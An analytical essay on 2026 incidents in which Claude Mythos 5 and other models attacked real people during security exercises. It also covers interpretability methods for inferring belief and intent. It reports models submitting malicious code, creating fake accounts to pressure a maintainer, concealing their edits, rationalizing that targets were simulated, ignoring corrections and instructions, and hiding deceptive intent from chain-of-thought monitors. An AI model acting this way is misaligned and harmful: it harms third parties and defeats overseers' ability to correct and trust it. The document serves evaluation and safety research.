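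Mythos 5 is the hardest model to classify, but recklessness fits better than wilful blindness. The model acknowledged possible real-world effects in most of its answers around the time it committed to the plan, and even a 5% chance of attacking strangers is hard to justify for the sake of a puzzle. It never ran a proper test of whether the internet was real, which seems to fit wilful blindness, but failing to check is different from arranging not to find out. The low probabilities it gave when asked also fall short of the belief that the *Global-Tech* test requires, and Anthropic found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

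The research model's mistake would weaken a charge that required knowledge, since the model tried to find out the truth and failed. Its one-sided reading of the evidence still looks negligent. A court would judge only the run that took place and count in the model's favor that it stopped, but a developer has to consider the 94.5% of replays in which it continued.

How to judge Opus 4.7's conduct depends largely on what kind of mistake it made. If it thought the organisers had obtained the company's consent, that was a mistake of fact, and it might not have known that its access was unauthorized. If it thought it was allowed to access any reachable site with the right name, it was mistaken about the rules, which rarely excuses a person. Its answers suggest a mistake of fact, although the grounds it stated suggest a mistake about the rules.

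### Attacks that continued under 16 corrections

The AISI incident differed from Anthropic's because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but a human reviewer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This attempt at concealment matters for judging intent because Anthropic had written that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done in the company's own four incidents.

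Järviniemi and colleagues tested how much evidence it would take for Mythos 5 to stop the attack. During long tasks, a summary replaces an agent's full record, and the researchers edited the summary from just before the model submitted its code. First they removed misleading words, such as "personas" for the people it was targeting. Then they added up to 16 corrections, such as that the maintainer was not an authorized target and that backdooring the project would affect real people. The model resumed the task from the edited summary, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. In separate runs, the researchers asked it about the maintainer.

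After about four corrections, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. It went on attacking anyway, in every run, even with all 16 corrections in place. ("Attacking" here includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out.)

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's message. The edited summary also still listed steps towards the attack among the things to do next, so it contradicted itself. This makes the three runs look less like open defiance, but they still aren't reassuring, because an agent with contradictory notes about whether to attack a stranger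 ought to stop and ask.

Other models besides Mythos 5 also had a gap between their answers and their actions. Of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause real harm. The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

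The gap could be read as hypocrisy, in which the model knows the truth and acts against it. Järviniemi and colleagues offer a less anthropomorphic explanation, that alignment training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If they are right, a laboratory that interviews a model about its values is testing something different from how the model will behave at work. Mythos 5 is also a real example of an agent that gives one answer under questioning and acts on another, which is hard to classify under Abbott and Sarch's account of knowledge.

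### Whether the reasoning was motivated

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was engaging in motivated reasoning, based on the arguments it gave as well as its wrong conclusion. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so lack of ability can't explain them.

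All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that allowed the attack, which was that the maintainer was not a real person. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that conclusion was false, and arguments for a false conclusion are more likely to be invalid.

Anthropic offers a rival explanation. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model trained in them may lean towards concluding that it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure, whether or not that conclusion is convenient. In training, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on these grounds in about 0.025% of episodes. In one episode, it correctly concluded that it was in a sandbox and used this to justify using a colleague's credit card.

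As its attack went on, Mythos 5 said more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, and it made more invalid arguments. A language model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in those 25 runs and found that the new evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one. A fixed habit of suspecting simulations wouldn't explain why the suspicion grew, so motivated reasoning, or at least momentum, fits the pattern better. A clearer test would reverse the incentive by giving the model a task it could finish only if it concluded that its surroundings were real. If it then began making bad arguments that they were real, that would be strong evidence of motivated reasoning.

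### Eight models in 100 scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each model started with notes on earlier failed attempts and had an authorized target. They measured how often the models instead tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
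|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
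| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model that reasoned the same way might well attack, and later OpenAI models did so more often. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% is probably too low, because it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs. The stated reasons come from the models' chains of thought, so they are open to the same doubts as any other self-report.

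GPT-6 Astra's 32% is difficult to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results it was receiving were fabricated. In nearly all the runs where it attacked, it had also reasoned about possible harm in the real world. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way, but these runs don't show how it would behave if it thought its targets were real.

### Better models or better guesses

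The newest Claude models attacked far less than Mythos 5, possibly because their training had improved or because they had noticed they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, though both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested.

A test can overstate the danger if a model attacks because it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and understate it if a model behaves well because it thinks its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs. The later Claude models mentioned it much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

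Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Staff found the other version much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. As part of its case for better training, Anthropic says it now considers leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 more alignment tasks of this general kind. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

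This is good evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning, since the two versions had a common origin. It doesn't fully answer AISI, because Anthropic also used simulations to measure the improvement, and the extra training might have made the model better at recognizing simulations.

When Anthropic restarted newer models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But when restarted at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined. In Anthropic's fully simulated replication, the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how much to worry. An agent that attacks whenever it is convinced that nothing is real would be safe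 only if it were never wrong about this, and the summer's incidents happened because models were wrongly convinced that nothing was real.

Excluding the runs in which a model mentioned a test would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Evidence from ordinary work would be more convincing, although models sometimes think they are in a simulation there too. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

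Anthropic's October assessment, published alongside AISI's study, covers the nine of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during AISI's tests. Anthropic looks closely at the main run and then at the other eight. It writes that the actions affected real people and organisations, while AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The two studies corroborate each other less than fully independent studies would, because the teams shared and discussed their findings.

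Both organisations have asked METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and allows its employees to share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR researchers have the same access to internal systems as staff. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the Claude incidents. Its closest publication is a brief note on its own tests, which reports that an initial scan found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026). Until METR's review appears, the main accounts of what Claude believed come from the company that trained it and the institute whose test went wrong.

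## What measurements inside a model can show about belief and intention

Calling Mythos 5 reckless assumes that it had a state of mind. The investigators of the 2026 incidents mostly inferred that state from what the model wrote and did, but Anthropic also examined the numbers the model computed between reading its input and producing its output. Philosophers disagree about what beliefs and intentions are, and how much we could learn about them from such numbers depends partly on who is right.

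### Prediction, representation or performance

Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, observers can attribute beliefs and goals to a system if doing so reliably predicts its behavior, without examining its internals. Two accounts of Mythos 5 can be compared by how well they predict its behavior. One is that it sincerely believed its targets were simulated and would have left real ones alone. The other is that it would pursue the task unless it had proof that a target was real. The second account fits Anthropic's resampling experiments better, which for Dennett is reason enough to attribute the goal to it.

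Representational views hold that an agent believes something only if an internal state carries that content and helps to drive the agent's behaviour. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that behaviour-only programmes like Dennett's have gradually lost favour to ones that also use facts about a system's internals. He separates the content of a mental state from the attitude towards it. "No copy of the data survives" could be the content of a belief, a goal or a mere supposition. A backup agent with that belief may be about to warn the customer, while one with that goal may be about to delete the last copy. Finding that the concepts "delete" and "backups" are active inside the agent would not show what it believes or intends, because they would also be active if it was representing "don't delete the backups".

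A third view, proposed by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and others, is that a language model plays a character. "It wanted to finish the task" would then be true of the character, much as it is true of Macbeth that he wants the crown. This view is more plausible if a model's apparent goals change with the role it is given than if they stay the same across roles. An internal sign that the model treats its actions as fiction would also be relevant. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's models, reports that when the assistant plays somebody other than Claude, its internal activity marks the responses as fictional. The model can apparently distinguish a role from its default character, but this doesn't settle whether the default character is also a role.

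On deflationary views, there is no belief or intention to find. Shanahan has argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge because it only predicts the next item in a sequence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was built to achieve with how it achieves it. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and people came to track the truth in some matters as a by-product. A model that predicts text might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that if no internal state passed reasonable tests for belief, it would probably not be useful to say that models have beliefs.

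Some deflationists hold that belief requires consciousness, and none of the measurements below could show that they are wrong. Chalmers suggests that researchers who want to avoid that dispute use a less demanding notion, under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. That notion is enough for a laboratory trying to predict what its model will do next, but someone deciding whether the model deserves blame may need the more demanding one.

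### Probing for what a model takes to be true

A language model turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, which it revises through many layers of computation. These numbers are called activations, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in the brain. A probe is a small separate program that tries to read something specific from them. To build one for truth, researchers feed the model many true and false statements, save its activations, and adjust the probe until it can tell the two groups apart. A simple probe calculates

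p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and *p* is the estimated probability that the model represents the statement as true. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two. If *h* is (3, 1), *w* is (1, −0.5) and *b* is −0.5, then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and *p* is about 0.88. An investigator could in principle take such a reading for "this folder holds the only copy" at the moment the backup agent issued its delete command.

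A probe might measure something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that had separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy on common facts. The original statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When they added negated statements, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated examples. The probes had detected something that merely coincided with truth in the original set. Researchers can't easily rule out every such coincidence, because they have to train probes on settled facts, which also tend to be widely believed and easy to check online.

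Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree. It should be *accurate* on questions where the model ought to know the answer. It should be *coherent*, so that rewording a statement doesn't change the measurement and a model that accepts a claim also rejects its negation. It should be *uniform*, working the same way across different subjects, such as penguins and backups. And the model should *use* it in deciding what to output. They report some weak evidence against uniformity, since another team found that the direction marking truth in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities.

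Testing for use requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a chosen direction *v* to the activation while the model is running:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. In the toy example, subtracting 3 from the first number of *h* lowers the probe's reading from 0.88 to 0.27. If the probe has found something the model relies on, the model should now act as though the statement were false. Chalmers describes an experiment of this kind on a network trained to play the board game Othello. Researchers could use probes to read the colour of the piece on each square from the network's activations. When they altered the activations to turn a black piece white, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring a belief in a machine, although the belief is only about a square on a game board.

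Goals are harder to probe for than beliefs. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know which statements are true, but they have no comparable list of cases in which they know what a model's goals are. Chalmers therefore finds it unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

One advantage of internal measurements over questioning is that they can capture a model's state while it acts. Chalmers distinguishes beliefs that are active at a given moment, which in a network would be in the activations, from beliefs that a system holds without using, which would be in the weights. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized it to enter a real company's site, it conceded that nobody had. It could have been representing this all along, or it could have inferred it only when asked. Activations recorded during the attack could help separate these possibilities, which a lawyer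 would want to do before saying that the model "knew".

### Translating activations into sentences

A probe answers only the question its designers thought to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that needs no question. They take two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the original activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing the error

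L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction. The researchers report quality as 1 − L/V, where *V* is the error from guessing the average activation every time. If the guess has an error of 1 and the reconstruction an error of 0.3, the score is 0.7. Their autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions preserved more than half of the variation in the activations.

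This training does not reward the verbalizer for describing the model's internal state accurately, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether its descriptions were connected to behaviour. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the next line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. When the steering was strong enough, about half the attempts produced the intended change, with lines ending in "mouse" or "house". The model had apparently represented the line's ending in advance, and that representation affected what it wrote.

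The descriptions also contain mistakes, and some quote sentences that were never in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the text the model had read. They had no known correct answers for claims about the model's thoughts, which are the claims that matter for intent.

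*What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the verbalizer partly inherited its "internal monologue" voice from its first training examples, which another Claude model wrote when asked to imagine what a model's thoughts would sound like. A later part of the training discouraged the verbalizer from drifting far from that style. A description that sounds like someone caught making excuses may therefore owe some of its tone to those examples.

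The tool has done best at detecting a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In one run of a blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail anyone and never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check this directly, because the model's true belief is unobservable, so they changed things that ought to make suspicion stronger or weaker. They compared tests with real use, steered the model towards or away from representing a test, and rewrote test questions to look more natural. The measured suspicion generally moved in the expected direction each time, although some of the differences from the rewriting were within the noise.

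The descriptions suggested suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any. The tool also flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, which the researchers treat as a rough noise level. But on the blackmail test it found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, probably because it sampled only 50 points in each long response. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how strongly a model believes anything.

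### Hidden doubts in Mythos 5

Anthropic used two tools, natural language autoencoders and the template lens, to examine the transcript in which Mythos 5 published malicious software. The template lens averages the activations that come just before a given word across a large body of text, then measures how closely a new activation resembles that average. If an activation resembles those that usually precede "perhaps", something connected with uncertainty may be present, even if the model then writes something else.

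Anthropic found that in sentences where Mythos 5 described, without hedging, its environment as simulated, representations of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" were active at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched control text. The autoencoder provided similar, tentative evidence. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the description of its activations included a "this is real" signal, although nothing in the surrounding text raised that possibility.

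If both results are right, Mythos 5 may have had doubts that it didn't write down. But neither tool detected both an attitude and its content, which Chalmers distinguishes. The lens detected uncertainty, which is an attitude, but not what the uncertainty was about. The autoencoder detected the content that something is real, but not whether the model believed it, doubted it or was only considering it. Anthropic regards agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that a concept was present, but here they detected different things.

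The word "real" is also ambiguous. At one point Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while according to the description, a "real Stripe Checkout page" had loaded. That could mean that the page belonged to the actual payment company, or only that a working page had loaded instead of an error. Comparing these runs with runs in a true simulation would help. If "real" also appeared in the descriptions of 19% of similar actions there, the 44 signals would not be evidence of hidden doubts.

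Anthropic also looked for rationalization in Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. It examined 2,430 answers in which the model described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated, and ran the autoencoder five times on each. An answer counted as showing a stable signal if at least ten of its words or word fragments carried signs of rationalization in at least three of the five runs. 103 answers (4%) met this standard. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing".

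Anthropic offers a benign reading of these descriptions. Mythos 5 did argue in its answers that its environment was simulated, and it probably would have continued the task afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may just be an accurate summary of the text. A defence lawyer's closing speech also builds a justification, whether or not the lawyer believes it. To show motivated reasoning, the tool would have to reveal that the wish to continue produced the argument.

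Anthropic asked the unreleased research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Anthropic found a stable rationalization signal in ten of the 210, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

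That contrast is suggestive, but its value depends on how many answers were in the second group. If the group consisted only of the other 15 answers, and the true rate of signals was the same 10 in 210, the chance of finding none would be

(1 − 10/210)¹⁵ ≈ 0.48

so an empty result would be about as likely as a coin landing heads. The rest of the evidence on the research model is more favourable to it. Anthropic found a consistent rationalization signal at only one point in the original transcript, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Elsewhere it found no sign of unwritten doubts about the simulation.

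Anthropic calls the Mythos 5 results inconclusive on their own, because autoencoders can produce false information and single words from the lens are hard to interpret. It gives the results some weight because the model's inconsistent answers under questioning support the same conclusion. The obvious next experiment is to steer Mythos 5 towards the suspected "this is real" state and see what changes.

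An agent that continued its attack under steering might still have the doubt, because recklessness means going ahead despite awareness of the risk. Researchers would therefore do better to look for smaller effects, such as more hedged answers, a search for a safer route or a check on who owned the target. If steering produced none of these, the state would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's test of use, and there would be little reason to call it a doubt.

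### Whether written reasoning contains the real reasons

Observers need measurements inside a model to establish intent because the chain of thought does not reliably contain the model's reasons. Chalmers points out that written reasoning can be unfaithful, giving false reasons for what a model does, and that it is probably incomplete even when what it includes is true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example of incompleteness. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward. It always gives an odd number when that line is removed, so the reward clearly influences the answer. The descriptions of its activations did mention the reward, and when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd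 numbers much more often. Since the edit didn't specify which number to give, it seems to have changed something the model was using to choose.

In other cases the hidden content contradicts the visible text. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* recounts how Mythos Preview inserted code that gave it permission to edit a file it shouldn't have been able to change, then removed the code and described the removal as innocent tidying. Representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active, and the verbalizer described a "cleanup to avoid detection". This is better evidence of intent than the rationalization signals in Mythos 5, because the verbalizer's description can't simply be a summary of what the model wrote. Anthropic stressed that such cover-ups were extremely rare.

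A deception signal inside a model doesn't always mean the model planned to deceive, so it matters when the signal appears. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the descriptions of its internal activity contained references to deception. Because these references appeared only when the model gave its answer, not before, the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead anyone. A second method supported this by tracing the answer mainly to a calculation the model had made before it used the calculator.

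Training could also make written reasoning less informative. If developers penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, it might learn to take them without mentioning them. The model would then appear to take fewer shortcuts to anyone monitoring only the text.

Such a change would affect how much an investigator could infer from a clean chain of thought. In an invented example, a model leaves 10% of its shortcuts unmentioned before the penalty and 40% after it, and an investigator considers it 50% likely that the model took a shortcut. If the model never mentions a shortcut it didn't take, silence lowers the probability to

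0.1 / (0.1 + 1) ≈ 9%

before the penalty, but only to 0.4/1.4 ≈ 29% after it. An admission would be as incriminating as before. Developers who penalised guilty-sounding thoughts could therefore make innocence harder to establish, including for models that had done nothing wrong.

Even when a model writes down a thought, it may be hard to connect that thought with the model's action. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 responded to signs that the internet was real by writing that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated.

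Mythos 5 may not have cared whether it was affecting real systems, or it may only have been solving a technical problem, and the text is the same in both cases. None of the five remarks came while it was considering a harmful action, so they are weak evidence of indifference to harm. Researchers could restart the run many times with the remarks removed. If Mythos 5 still attacked just as often, the remarks probably had little effect on whether it attacked.

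### Everyday categories and their internal counterparts

The researchers who build these tools make fairly modest claims for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using the autoencoder to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, which other, possibly more resource-intensive methods can then check. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how the team at Google DeepMind had moved to more pragmatic research, based on tasks that can be tested on today's models. A tool that helps an investigator decide where to look may still be far from able to establish that a model intended harm.

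Knowledge has the best-established internal counterpart of all the states of mind that observers attribute to AI agents. In the Othello experiment, researchers found internal states that matched the board position, and editing those states changed the network's moves. The evidence is thinner for general knowledge in large language models, where truth probes have failed when statements were reworded in simple ways. Nobody has yet shown that a probe can detect whether an agent knew, in the middle of a long task, that it was about to harm someone.

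Researchers have also measured an internal counterpart to doubt, at least for doubt about whether a situation is a test, and that measurement passed three separate checks. The doubts that Anthropic suspects in Mythos 5 have not passed any comparable check, so they justify further investigation but don't establish that the model was aware of the risk.

Measurements inside a model give only partial evidence about intention. The rhyme experiment found a plan, but a very short one, and longer-lasting aims have been found mainly in models deliberately trained to have them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in how developers score models. Automated investigators equipped with the autoencoder sometimes uncovered this aim without seeing the training data. Dubach puts their success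 rate at 12–15%, four or five times that of investigators without the autoencoder. For the backup agent, an investigator would also need to know whether the agent destroyed the second copy as a means to its goal or merely foresaw the destruction as a side effect, and no published measurement distinguishes the two.

The evidence for rationalization is weak, for the reasons Anthropic gives. The evidence for concealment is somewhat better, because in a few cases the internal signals contradicted an innocent explanation the model had written.

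Researchers have not so far measured a counterpart to malice inside a model, although some results might seem to provide one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how strongly an activation disposes a model to say a given word, now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens picked out the words "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests of other models, it picked out "leverage" and "manipulation". When the researchers suppressed representations such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes showed harmful behaviour it had not shown before.

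The tool needs more testing. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on a much older and smaller model, and warns that a lens can score well on some measures just by predicting common words. Even if the readings are accurate, they are evidence of deceit and strategy, and an agent can use both against people without being hostile to them, as when a thief tricks a guard, usually because he wants the money and not because he cares whether the guard suffers.

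Hostility might be measurable in principle. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of Anthropic's research, summarises a 2026 paper that found that representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence its output. But a model can represent anger merely because it is reading an angry email. To find malice in the backup agent, researchers would have to identify a state that represented this customer's suffering as a goal. They would then have to show that the agent destroyed the backups even when the disk had plenty of room, and that it stopped destroying them when that state was suppressed.
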